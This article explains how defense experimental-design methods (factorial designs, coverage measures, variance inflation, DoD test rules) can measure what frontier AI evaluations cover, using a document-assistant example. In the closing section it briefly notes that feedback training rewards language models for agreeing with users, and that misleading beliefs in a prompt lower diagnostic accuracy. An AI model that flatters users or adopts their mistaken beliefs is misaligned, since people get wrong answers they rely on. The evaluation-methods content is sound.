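# Using defense experimental design to measure what frontier AI evaluations cover

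## How a designed test differs from a collection of test questions

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing in advance which conditions to test, and how often, so that the results answer a stated question. The British statistician Ronald Fisher developed its core methods for farm trials in the 1920s and 1930s, and engineers later used them in chemistry, manufacturing and weapons testing. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, promotes them as a way to cover a system's operational envelope, the full range of conditions in which it has to work. DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) summarizes the case for them. AI evaluators face a similar problem, because people use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, for more tasks than any test team could list.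 The model's deployment space is every combination of users, tasks, inputs, tools and settings in which people use it after release, and evaluators can test only a small part of it.

An evaluation is a structured attempt to measure how a frontier AI model behaves. Some evaluators search for inputs that make the model misbehave; others watch people work with it. The most familiar kind of evaluation is the automated benchmark, in which the evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, scores each output and reports the share that were correct. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced draft guidance on these benchmarks.

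Suppose a developer tests an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. The developer writes 400 questions in English about short memos, and the assistant gets 392 right. The 98% score describes exactly how the assistant did on those questions, but it is no evidence of how it would do on questions in Portuguese about an 80-page contract, unless the developer has a separate reason to think that language and length make no difference.

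NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score, and they still cover only similar questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a score supports a broader inference only under stated conditions that connect the two. The usual condition is that the questions are a random sample of the cases of interest, and benchmarks often do not meet it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever questions were easy to get. Repeating the test does not fix this, because a benchmark can produce the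 same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to measure.

*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) defines external validity as the probability that two independent repetitions of a study, each with freshly drawn conditions, give similar results. To compute it, the experimenter has to specify which conditions may vary, over what range, and how likely each value is. A designed test begins with the same specification. Any claim about unseen conditions then holds only within the specified range.

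### The parts of a designed test

The basic terms come from engineering, and DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) define several of them for test officers. The response is the outcome the tester measures, such as whether the assistant's answer was correct. A factor is a condition that may change the response, such as the language of the question. Levels are the values a factor takes in the test, such as English and Portuguese.

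A run is one combination of factor levels, for example a Portuguese question about a long document. A trial is one execution of the model on one input, which gives one scored response. Engineering texts often use the two words interchangeably because a single missile shot is both, but in model testing one run can include many trials. *TCARD* (2026) studied 15 optional prompt instructions with exactly three switched on at a time, which allows 455 combinations. It tested 21 of these by giving a small open-weight model the same 200 arithmetic problems under each, for a total of 21 runs and 4,200 trials. Doubling the number of problems would make the estimates for those 21 combinations more precise, but it would add no direct observations of the other 434.

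Randomization means running the trials in random order. DOT&E's course for test officers illustrates the need for it with the example of a crew that fires all its short-range shots before its long-range ones. The crew improves with practice, so the weapon looks better at long range than it is. A model does not get tired or practiced between separate trials, but the provider may update it halfway through a test, or the evaluator may change the grading program. If all the English trials came before the change and all the Portuguese trials after it, any resulting difference in scores would look like an effect of language.

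Replication means doing more than one trial of the same run, which shows how much the response varies when the chosen conditions don't change. It is easy to leave out when each trial is expensive. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a test of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) that had six factors and 144 runs, each executed once. Without replicates, an experimenter must estimate chance variation indirectly, usually by assuming that the more complicated effects are zero. An experimenter testing a language model must also choose what to repeat. Asking the same question again measures how inconsistent the model is on that question, while asking a new question under the same conditions also picks up differences between questions. The statistical models that NIST recommends estimate these two sources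 of variation separately.

### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose that the document assistant fails at the following rates, which its developer does not yet know.

| | Short document | Long document |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 2% | 2% |
| Portuguese question | 2% | 30% |

A careful developer might start from the ordinary case, English questions about short documents, and change one thing at a time. The result stays at 2% for English questions about long documents and for Portuguese questions about short ones. The developer concludes that neither length nor language matters and expects about 2% when both change. Nothing in the data contradicts this wrong conclusion, because the plan never included a Portuguese question about a long document, and more trials on the same plan would only make the developer more confident in it.

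A two-by-two factorial design tests all four combinations, so its results can be used to estimate both main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average change in the response when one factor moves between levels. For language, it is the average failure rate in Portuguese, (2 + 30) / 2 = 16%, minus the average in English, 2%, or 14 percentage points. Length has the same main effect. An interaction is a change in one factor's effect that depends on the level of another. Moving from short to long documents adds nothing to the failure rate in English and 28 points in Portuguese, so the interaction is 28 points (many textbooks halve this figure). When an interaction is this large, the main effects are poor summaries. The 14-point effect of language is an average of zero for short documents and 28 points for long ones, and does not describe either.

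The factorial design also needs fewer trials for the same comparisons. With 100 trials in each of its four cells, 400 in all, each main effect compares 200 trials with the other 200. A one-at-a-time plan would need 600 trials to make two comparisons of that size, with 200 at the starting point and 200 after each change. With three factors, the one-at-a-time plan needs twice as many trials as the factorial, according to Stat-Ease's *The Magic of Multifactor Testing* (2022).

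Those slides retell a case from the statistician George Box. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF tested three design factors at two levels each. In an accelerated test, bearings made with six of the eight combinations lasted between 16 and 26 hours, and the other two lasted 85 and 128. Both of the longer-lasting designs had the same two factors at their high level, one of them the heat treatment of the inner ring. An engineer who raised either factor alone would have seen no improvement worth pursuing. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, Box thought this was probably why the industry had made such bearings for decades without finding the improvement.

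Language models show interactions too. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency. For GPT-4o-mini, asking for output in JSON, a structured text format, raised the share of problems solved from 73.8% to 79.3% when it was the only change to the prompt. Averaged over all the personas and degrees of urgency, the same request lowered the share from 78.1% to 75.4%. Adding up the separate effects of JSON, an expert persona and moderately urgent wording predicts that the model would solve 85.4% of the problems with all three together, but it solved 73.2%.

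Chance could have affected that 12-point gap. The prediction equals the three single-change scores added together, minus twice the baseline, so a baseline that happened to come out low would inflate every prediction for that model. The newer GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent pattern of this kind, and all five models are now old. The experiment is good evidence that such interactions occur, but only weak evidence of how common they are today. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) tests systems closer to the document assistant, in which one model finds relevant passages and another writes the answer. How well the documents supported the answers depended on which two models were paired, so the ranking of the answer-writing models changed with the model that found the passages.

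An interaction can also hide a factor's effect. In DOT&E's worked example, testers measure detection range against slow and fast targets, with and without countermeasures, in three trials per combination. Average range is nearly the same for slow targets (3.8) and fast ones (3.6) because speed has opposite effects in the two situations, and these nearly cancel. From slow to fast targets, range rises from 1.4 to 3.2 with countermeasures and falls from 6.3 to 4.0 without them.

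Some testers object that a factorial design leaves too few trials in each condition when the total is small. DOT&E responded with a simulation that put all 12 trials into one condition. This gave a narrower confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) for that condition, but no information about the other three. Keeping three trials in each condition and estimating the chance variation from all 12 together narrowed the intervals in the worked example by 25 to 50%. This gain depends on results varying by about the same amount in every condition. The variance of pass-or-fail scores changes with the failure rate, from about 0.02 at a 2% failure rate to 0.21 at 30%, so an evaluator who scores answers as right or wrong may not get this gain.

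*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends one-at-a-time testing as a first look when there are many parameters and little time, but warns that it cannot detect interactions. A full factorial design quickly becomes large, since ten factors at two levels each make 1,024 combinations. Fractional designs test a chosen subset of those combinations, but they cannot tell some effects apart.

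### Four meanings of coverage

Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests exercise. There is no settled equivalent for AI agents, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that practitioners instead rely on judgments that vary by project. This is partly because "coverage" refers to at least four different quantities.

Coverage most often means the share of listed conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the tests tried. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage this way, so tests that trigger three of an agent's ten tools have a coverage of 0.30. One trivial call to a tool counts as much as varied use of it. Evaluators can also count coverage by topic. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities in a European Union taxonomy and found none about self-replication or evading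 human oversight.

Coverage can also mean the share of expected use that the tests represent, so that common conditions weigh more than rare ones. The test plan for a military broadcast network in DOT&E's appendices assigned 25 trials to some combinations and 5 to others to mimic operations. In a third sense, coverage is how precisely the tester knows performance in each part of the space. Characterization requires this kind of coverage because it estimates performance across the whole space, rather than producing one average or searching for failures. Finally, coverage can mean the share of existing failures that the tests find. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) defines it as the fraction of known faulty programs that a set of test inputs exposes, and sets written by AI agents reached 0.838 with 20 inputs.

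The document assistant example shows how far these can differ. Suppose 60% of real questions are in English about short documents, 20% in English about long ones, 15% in Portuguese about short ones and 5% in Portuguese about long ones. The last two columns below cover only Portuguese questions about long documents, where the assistant fails 30% of the time. The intervals assume the observed failure rate for those questions is exactly 30%.

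| Test suite | Combinations tried | Expected use represented | 95% interval for the failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time, 100 trials in each of three cells | 75% | 95% | No data | 0% |
| One trial in each of four cells | 100% | 100% | Almost uninformative | 30% |
| 400 trials in proportion to use | 100% | 100% | 15% to 52% | Over 99% |
| 100 trials in each of four cells | 100% | 100% | 22% to 40% | Over 99% |

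The one-at-a-time suite covers 95% of expected use but cannot reveal the assistant's one serious weakness. The four-trial suite tries every combination but will probably miss the weakness too. The two larger suites differ in what they estimate well. Equal allocation gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate for the weak combination, but its raw average failure rate is 9%, while users would experience a rate of 3.4%. The evaluator therefore has to reweight the results by expected use before quoting an overall rate.

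In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) found the same divergence in a working system. A program read the policy of an airline customer-service agent, extracted 30 requirements and wrote three scenarios for each, which filled all 90 cells of its own grid. Yadav then planted seven defects, one at a time. The full suite detected one of them, where detection meant that the pass rate fell by more than ten points and the fall was statistically significant.

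Much of this comes down to arithmetic. When Yadav removed the agent's tool for cancelling reservations, only 12 of the 90 scenarios involved that tool, and the agent had been passing eight of them. If nothing else had changed, the pass rate could have fallen by at most 8/90, or about nine points, which is under the threshold. On a separate set of 50 hand-written tasks, all three tasks that needed the tool and had passed before now failed, yet total passes rose from 25 to 27 because of unrelated variation in other tasks. The damage became visible only when the affected tasks were examined separately. Another defect, a deleted policy clause, touched none of the 90 scenarios because the program had never extracted that clause as a requirement, so even full coverage of the extracted requirements would have missed it. The size of these effects is uncertain, because the experiment was a small pilot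 with one trial per scenario, and two of those three hand-written tasks failed when repeated with the tool in place. The nine-point limit, however, depends only on the baseline results.

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) avoid the confusion by scoring their generated tests twice, once against 125 regulatory requirements and once against 25 faults they had planted. Planting faults is the usual way to measure the share of failures found, since nobody can count the failures a released model still contains. The resulting percentage applies to real faults only as far as they resemble the planted ones.

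## What the Pentagon asks of a test before accepting it

These differences matter most when someone has to decide, before testing begins, whether a plan covers enough. In US weapons procurement, DOT&E makes that decision for the largest and most closely watched programs. The military services' own agencies run operational tests, in which trained service members use a system under realistic conditions. DOT&E reviews their plans, monitors the tests and reports separately to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Its memoranda and manuals since 2009 describe what a reviewer can check about a test's coverage before there are results.

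### From recommendation to requirement

The practice began with outside criticism. A National Research Council panel examined operational test plans for several systems, including the Longbow Apache helicopter and a missile warning system, for *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998). The panel found some good techniques, such as randomization and fractional factorial designs, but no evidence of a methodical approach to planning. Evaluators usually averaged results across all environments and compared the average with the requirement, which hid differences between environments.

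The panel recommended that the plan for every major program state the test's purpose, its factors and how testers would handle them, the test environment and its constraints, how much results vary within and between scenarios, and how testers would record data. Comparing the two kinds of variation helps testers divide trials between repeats and new scenarios. If repeated trials of one scenario give nearly the same result, more repeats add little, and testers can run more scenarios instead. The panel also advised testing more heavily where performance changes fastest. A missile may almost always hit at short range and almost always miss at long range, so trials at the distances in between are the most informative.

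Catherine Warner, then DOT&E's science adviser, described the slow response. According to Warner (2013), in *Report on the Test Science Roadmap*, no Pentagon guidance or requirement called for statistical techniques in testing before 2010. The heads of the services' test agencies did endorse designed experiments a year earlier, in DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009), but they still disagreed about how to apply them. In October 2010 the office's director, J. Michael Gilmore, listed what he would look for before approving a plan. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010) has five elements:

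- a goal that reflects how well the whole mission succeeds in a realistic environment
- quantitative responses that matter to the mission
- the factors that affect those responses, with good breadth of coverage across their levels
- a method for varying the factors across both developmental tests, which engineers run during design, and operational tests
- power and confidence for the responses where these measures make sense.

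The 1998 panel had urged the services to adopt standard templates for test planning. Gilmore did not want plans written from a template, because each program was different.

### What the designed tests found

Warner's report summarizes more than 20 cases, and the clearest surprise came from the Apache Block III helicopter. Analysts used a designed experiment in its operational test and found that expecting pilots to also control an unmanned aircraft can hinder the mission. A test that reported only the crews' average success with the new helicopter would have hidden this effect, and the Army might have kept treating drone control as purely beneficial. The finding deserves some caution because Warner gives no effect size and describes the data as very noisy.

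In another experiment, operators sent forces against enemy targets while monitoring spoken or visual messages, with time pressure set at named levels (low, medium or high). High time pressure raised their workload and worsened their performance, especially when they had to follow several sources of information at once. Because of this interaction, a tester who varied only the time pressure, with a single source of information, would have underestimated its effect.

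Most of the numbers in the case studies concern the size of the tests. Developmental testers of the SPY-1D ship radar changed one factor at a time and needed 2,880 test points. Analysts later estimated that a designed experiment could have cut this by a factor of ten, although nobody ran the smaller test. For a new air-to-ground missile, planners reduced 1,080 possible targeting conditions to a feasible test of 68 shots.

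The Army's chemical agent detector provides better evidence, because testers actually ran the smaller program. The first round repeated every condition 16 times and produced more than 10,000 data points. Follow-on tests used six repeats and produced fewer than 1,000. Much of the reduction came from measuring how long the detector took to respond, instead of only whether it responded. An evaluator of the document assistant could similarly score the share of required facts that each answer includes, as long as that score still reflects what users need.

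DOT&E collected these cases while it was promoting the methods, so they show what a good design can achieve but can't be used to estimate how often one does.

### The Navy's mistakes

By 2013 the services had adopted the vocabulary of experimental design, but Gilmore thought the Navy's operational test command had missed the method's purpose. He sent the command eight corrections in DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013). Several address mistakes that are just as easy to make when testing a language model.

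One concerned the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a guided rocket. Testers fired all the low-altitude shots at short range and all the high-altitude shots at long range. Performance differed between the two groups, but nobody could tell whether altitude or range was the main cause, a problem statisticians call confounding. Firing more shots on the same plan would have given a more precise estimate of the difference without explaining it. The developer of the document assistant would have the same problem if it tested only English questions about short documents and Portuguese questions about long ones.

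The command also tended to take its factors from the requirements document. It proposed to test a ship-defense missile mainly against single targets because the requirement mentioned only those, although the Navy also uses the missile against several targets at once. In other plans it identified an important condition but did not control it. For the assault ship LHA-6, the draft plan listed the angle of an incoming threat as something to record during the test. The angle could change the result because the ship's guns are not symmetrical. The testers could have chosen it, since they were steering the targets by remote control. An AI evaluator does the same thing by sampling questions first and tagging their language afterwards. The evaluator may discover only after spending the budget that the sample contains hardly any Portuguese questions about long documents.

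Gilmore also rejected the command's advice to drop factors to keep a test small. Full factorial designs grow with each added factor, but other designs spread a fixed number of trials over more conditions, and the analysis uses all the trials to estimate each effect. Because the trials are analyzed together, those in one condition also help measure chance variation in the others. A tester who drops a condition should therefore move its trials to other conditions instead of shrinking the test.

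### Why the number of trials is not enough

A month later Gilmore wrote to all five operational test agencies about how they justified the size of their tests. The agencies often planned to compare one average across all conditions with a required value, and calculated the power of that comparison, meaning the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013) explains that this calculation cannot be used to distinguish a good plan from a flawed one of the same size, because it depends on the number of trials, the variability of the results, the size of the difference and the confidence level, but not on where the trials lie in the operational envelope.

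Suppose the developer of the document assistant can run 400 trials. One plan uses all of them on English questions about short documents, and another uses 100 on each combination of language and length. If the assumed overall failure rate is the same, both plans have the same power to show that the average is below some limit, but only the second could reveal the combination the assistant handles poorly.

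DOT&E therefore asks testers to calculate power for each factor. In this example, power is the probability of detecting a stated difference between English and Portuguese, and it is zero for a plan with no Portuguese questions. An adequate design has "enough test points placed in the right locations" to answer the questions the test is meant to answer. Gilmore accepted a single comparison in a few cases, such as body armor, where the product must meet a fixed threshold and users need to be confident that it does. The document assistant might have a similar threshold for showing one employee's private files to another, but the result would still hold only for the conditions tested.

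### Matching the design to the question

The right locations depend on what the tester wants to know. The July 2013 memorandum pairs common goals with designs that may suit them. The last column below adds an equivalent question about the document assistant.

| Goal | Designs DOT&E suggests | Question about the document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Characterize performance, or check requirements, across varied conditions | Response surface, optimal, factorial, fractional factorial | How does the failure rate change with language and length? |
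| Compare systems | Factorial, fractional factorial, matched pairs, optimal | Where is the new version better than the old one? |
| Screen for important factors | Factorial, fractional factorial | Which of 12 conditions deserve a closer look? |
| Find problem cases | Combinatorial, orthogonal arrays, space-filling | Which combination of file type and browser crashes the software? |
| Optimize performance | Response surface, optimal | How many passages should the assistant retrieve? |
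| Predict performance in use | Response surface, optimal, accelerated life tests | How will it do on 60-page documents after tests at 40 and 80 pages? |
| Make performance robust | Response surface, Taguchi, orthogonal arrays | Which instructions keep it accurate in every language? |

Testers use a response surface design to fit a curve over conditions that vary continuously, such as length. For an optimal design, software picks the test points that score best on a chosen mathematical criterion. Orthogonal arrays are balanced sets of runs. Engineers use Taguchi designs to find settings that work well despite conditions they cannot control.

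To compare two systems, the memorandum recommends giving both the same tests under the same conditions. This is usually much easier with language models than with weapons, because an evaluator can ask two models the same questions with almost no extra effort.

A test design that is good for one goal can be poor for another. DOT&E considers combinatorial designs inappropriate for characterization in most cases, because they have little power to detect differences in performance. It also warns against testing only the most stressful cases. Such a test may find problems, but because every trial combines several severe conditions, the tester cannot separate their effects or infer how the system performs in milder conditions. Likewise, when an AI red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, chooses prompts because they are difficult, the failure rate on those prompts is not an estimate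 of the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Measuring a plan before running it

Once the goal is clear, a reviewer can calculate several properties of a plan from its list of runs alone. The reviewer first determines which statistical model the plan can support. A first-order model contains only main effects, while a second-order model adds interactions between pairs of factors and curvature for continuous factors. DOT&E considers second-order models generally adequate for characterization because a few main effects and simple interactions dominate most systems. An evaluator would have to check whether this holds for a language model. For designs with two levels per factor, engineers use a plan's resolution to grade how well it separates these effects.

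**Correlation** measures how closely two factors vary together across the plan. The tester codes the levels as numbers, such as −1 for English and +1 for Portuguese, and divides the factors' covariance by the product of their standard deviations. The result is 0 when the factors have no linear relationship and 1 or −1 when they always change together, as altitude and range did in the rocket test.

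**The variance inflation factor** shows what this costs. It is the variance of an estimated effect divided by the variance it would have if the factor were uncorrelated with the others:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a test factor's variation that the other factors in the model can predict. The ideal VIF is 1, and DOT&E advises keeping it below 5. Its square root is how many times wider the confidence interval for the factor's effect becomes because of this correlation.

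Suppose most of the company's long documents are in Portuguese. The developer collects 190 English questions about short documents, 190 Portuguese questions about long ones, and only 10 for each of the other two combinations. The correlation between language and length is 0.9, which gives a variance inflation factor of 5.3. In a model with main effects only, the interval for the effect of language is 2.3 times as wide as it would be with 100 trials per combination. The developer would need about 2,100 trials in these proportions to match the precision of 400 trials split evenly.

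**Scaled prediction variance** describes how precisely the results will predict performance at a particular point in the space. In its usual textbook form, it is the variance of the prediction, multiplied by the number of trials N and divided by the variance of a single result:

SPV(x) = N x′(X′X)⁻¹x

The matrix X has one row for each trial, and x describes the condition for which the tester wants to predict the result. When the model estimates every combination separately, the formula reduces to the total number of trials divided by the number in that combination. If 400 trials are split evenly among four combinations, the value is 4 for each. A combination with 10 of the 400 trials has a value of 40.

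A **fraction-of-design-space plot** shows what share of the space lies at or below each level of scaled prediction variance. In DOT&E's example, design A keeps the variance below 4 over nearly 80% of the space, compared with roughly 55% for design B. DOT&E concludes that design A is better for predicting performance across the operational envelope.

The table below shows the measures for four ways of dividing 400 trials. Each allocation gives the number of trials for English short, English long, Portuguese short and Portuguese long, in that order. The inflation factors are based on a model with main effects only, while the prediction variances are based on one that treats every combination separately.

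| Allocation of trials | Correlation | VIF | Scaled prediction variance | Combinations at 4 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 100% |
| 240, 80, 60, 20 (expected use) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7, 5, 6.7, 20 | 25% |
| 190, 10, 10, 190 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.1, 40, 40, 2.1 | 50% |
| 200, 0, 0, 200 | 1 | Infinite | 2, no estimate, no estimate, 2 | 50% |

A power calculation for the overall average would give the same result for all four plans. The plan that follows expected use also has perfect scores for correlation and variance inflation, yet its prediction for the assistant's weakest combination has five times the variance of the equal plan's. The last column also has a weakness, because it counts every combination equally even though the one combination that the expected-use plan predicts well accounts for 60% of real questions. A developer who cares mainly about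 typical users could reasonably weight the plot by use, while one who worries about rare but serious failures would look at the worst value.

Optimal designs build such preferences into the choice of test points. An I-optimal design minimizes the average prediction variance over the space, and a G-optimal design minimizes the maximum. A D-optimal design is meant to estimate the effects themselves precisely. Testers have to choose among these criteria themselves, because software cannot decide what the test is for.

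These measures also assume that scores vary equally in every condition, but pass-or-fail scores often don't. In the equal plan, the scaled prediction variance is 4 everywhere, but the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points in the assistant's strong combinations and 4.6 points in its weak one. An evaluator who suspects a weak area should give it extra trials.

### What the statistics cannot show

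Every number in that table would stay the same if the assistant failed on all scanned documents. Language and length don't indicate whether a document is a scan, so the plan could score perfectly and still miss the failure. DOT&E states this limit explicitly. Gilmore began his reviews with the response, the factors, their levels and the statistical model, and he called these choices "paramount" even though they are hard to quantify. They depend on people who know the system and how others will use it.

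The memorandum also warns that experimental design offers no "magical" way to predict performance in untested regions. Scaled prediction variance can make such predictions look safer than they are. Suppose a developer tests half the questions on one-page documents and half on 80-page documents. If the developer assumes that quality changes linearly with length, the scaled prediction variance is 2 at each end and about 1 at 40 pages, where nothing was tested. At 160 pages it is about 10, which would make the estimate seem rough but usable.

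All of these values assume a straight-line relationship between document length and quality. If the software silently cuts off documents after 50 pages, quality may be steady up to that point and then drop sharply. The prediction for 40 pages will then be wrong even though it has the lowest variance, and the prediction for 160 pages may bear no relation to the actual quality. A few trials at intermediate lengths would test the assumption within the range, but testing it beyond the range requires trials on longer documents.

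*Taking the Next Step*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that supports DOT&E, noted that many programs had designed their tests well but then failed to use the design in the analysis. A developer who runs the balanced plan but publishes only the average failure rate of 9% discards what the test showed about language and length.

### The 2024 rules for AI

In December 2024 the Pentagon put its operational test policy into a new instruction and a set of manuals. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) says testers should use scientific methods, and gives design of experiments, statistical inference and big data analytics as examples. The rule on plan approval is much stricter. For programs on the oversight list of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), no operational test may begin until DOT&E has approved the plan as adequate. If testers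 lose required data or fail to collect them, the test remains incomplete unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

A companion document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), covers what the overall test strategy must contain. Planners describe the factors and levels, the sample size and, "where appropriate", statistical measures such as power and confidence. The manual replaced a 2017 guidebook. In an edition of that guidebook, DOT&E had asked for more detail, including complete test designs for the initial operational test and analysis plans to support the power calculations. In November 2025, the Test and Evaluation Enterprise's *T&E Memoranda* page still listed the 2010 guidance and both 2013 memoranda outside its archive.

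The Department of Defense has a separate manual for testing AI systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It requires testers to define the operational space, collect evidence and explain how the system performs throughout that space. Much of the manual concerns data. Developers and testers share one test dataset so that both can evaluate the model in the same way, but testers also keep an independent dataset that the developers never see. The independent dataset must represent operations and include examples unlike the training data, so that testers can see how the system handles changing conditions. It should also become more comprehensive over time.

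The manual requires the operational test agencies to define criteria for an adequate test. It gives two kinds of measure as examples but sets no minimum score for either.

Measures of dataset diversity compare the test data with the training data. They can show when a test merely repeats the training data, but they are a poor measure of coverage, because a test set can differ greatly from the training data and still leave out most of the conditions in which people will use the system. They are also hard to apply to a frontier model when the evaluator cannot access its training data.

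Measures of feature interactions check whether combinations of conditions that occur in operations also occur in the dataset. This is much closer to what an evaluator of the document assistant needs. The one-factor-at-a-time suite contains both languages and both lengths, so an evaluator who counted individual levels would find no gap, but one who checked pairs would see that it has no Portuguese questions about long documents. Checking pairs first requires a list of the features that matter in operations, which brings back the problem of choosing the factors.

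None of this applies directly to a chatbot. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, because the Pentagon regarded the test procedures for it as the most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until their test procedures mature. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, since the manual also tells planners to account for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. A generative system that the Pentagon buys through its normal acquisition process still comes under the general instruction, including DOT&E's power of approval if the system is on the oversight list, but the manual gives its testers no AI-specific procedures to follow.

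### A smaller test office

Five months after these rules took effect, the office that applies them lost about half its staff. In a May 27, 2025, memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate redundant functions and any not required by law. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, the order cut the workforce from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Hegseth argued that the change would get weapons to troops faster and save $300 million a year, but he did not explain which functions would go or how the change would save the money.

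Senator Elizabeth Warren said the order would "gut the office" that makes sure equipment is safe. A former senior defense official was less worried and told Defense One that the services, which run the tests and write the first evaluations, still had a robust testing system. The official considered a change to the testing standards more serious, and the order did not appear to include one. The official's point about safety is fair, but it doesn't address who checks whether the services' plans meet those standards. The Navy had trained staff and written guidance in 2013, and an outside reviewer still had to object to its plans.

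A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list in 2025. That is almost four programs for each of the office's 45 people, including administrative staff, compared with fewer than two before. The officers who assess individual programs reported receiving more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. These officers have an interest in the size of their office, but they are also best placed to know which plans they no longer have time to read closely.

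A stoppage on a support contract also interrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure space it needs for classified programs. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build its own repository for digital test data instead of relying on one that the Institute for Defense Analyses manages. It also asked whether programs outside the major acquisition category need explicit requirements to meet Congress's expectations for oversight. Some officers feared that the services could avoid certain tests by using an acquisition route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. As of June 2026, DOT&E was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

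## Describing where a model will be used as factors and levels

A reviewer can calculate a plan's correlations and prediction variances only after someone has chosen the factors. Military testers choose them by describing the battlespace. In an example from AFOTEC (2009), the Air Force's operational test center, the factors for attacking a target with a bomb might be the aircraft's altitude, from 5,000 to 25,000 feet, and the types of threat nearby. An evaluator can describe a language model's deployment space in the same way, but the list of candidate factors is far longer and nobody can show that it is complete.

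### From a decision to a list of candidates

The description starts with the decision that the test will inform. Suppose the developer of the document assistant must decide whether to open it to every employee or only to the legal department. That decision determines which users and documents belong in the space and what counts as a failure. If the developer were only choosing between two models, the test could leave out a condition that lowered both models' performance equally, because it would not change the choice.

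The next step is to break use into tasks. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, advises military testers to split each user task into the mental steps it requires and rank them by complexity. To tell an employee whether a hotel bill is within the travel policy, for example, the assistant must find the policy, recognize the version in force and compare the price with the limit. Testers can then list conditions that could make each step fail, such as a badly scanned policy or an obsolete copy still on file. A diagram of the system also helps, because each component and connection can add factors.

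O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, lists candidate factors for systems that, like the document assistant, answer from a fixed collection of documents. The table below shows some of them.

| Category | Candidate factors | Examples of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Domain expertise, time available | Novice, mid-career, advanced |
| Prompts | False assumptions, jargon, typos, several instructions at once, requests for forbidden information | Unintentional or adversarial request |
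| Documents | Machine readability, authority, whether a newer version exists | Digital from the start, good scan, poor scan, mixed |
| Collection | Whether it includes the topic, whether it contains distracting documents | Yes, no |
| System | Model and surrounding software | Fixed within a test, compared between tests |
| Answers | Number of sources the answer needs, whether the correct answer is "no" | One document, two, several that contradict each other |

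Some prompt factors reflect known weaknesses of language models. Training on human feedback rewards models for agreeing with users, so O'Brien recommends questions that contain a false statement, questions whose correct answer is "no", and questions whose answers are not in the documents.

In a designed experiment, a tester sets the factors before a trial and observes the responses. O'Brien's tables include both. The table for users lists success rate and completion time, each with and without the language model. Both are responses, and the factor is whether the user has the model. The table for answers lists consistency, which a tester can only observe, and the number of sources an answer needs, which the tester sets by choosing the question. An evaluator who borrows from the tables should therefore check whether each entry can be set before the trial.

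O'Brien warns that even a short list soon produces more factors than anyone can test. The tables for prompts, documents and the collection have 29 rows in total, which would make about 537 million combinations at two levels each.

### Cutting the list

In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary differences in patients' wording change the diagnoses that language models suggest. They had to choose which differences to test, and did not try to list every source of variation. They started with their own intuitions about how patients might present the same case differently, sorted these into content, format and tone, and tried them out on exam questions. They favored factors they could change independently and avoided any that presupposed another. For example, a user's confidence in a mistaken belief has no value if the user has no such belief.

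The trial run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now dated, and 949 diagnostic questions from a medical exam benchmark. Adding a misleading belief to the question changed whether the answer was correct in 31.6% of cases and lowered accuracy from 59.9% to 49.2%. Adding a sentence about the patient's anxiety and urgency changed 13.6% of cases but lowered accuracy only to 58.7%, because newly correct answers nearly offset newly wrong ones. Some of these changes would have happened even with identical wording, because the model's output was partly random. The misleading belief is clearly worth including in a test of that model, but the case for including urgency is weaker. Li and colleagues add that a weak result is evidence only against the version of the factor they tried.

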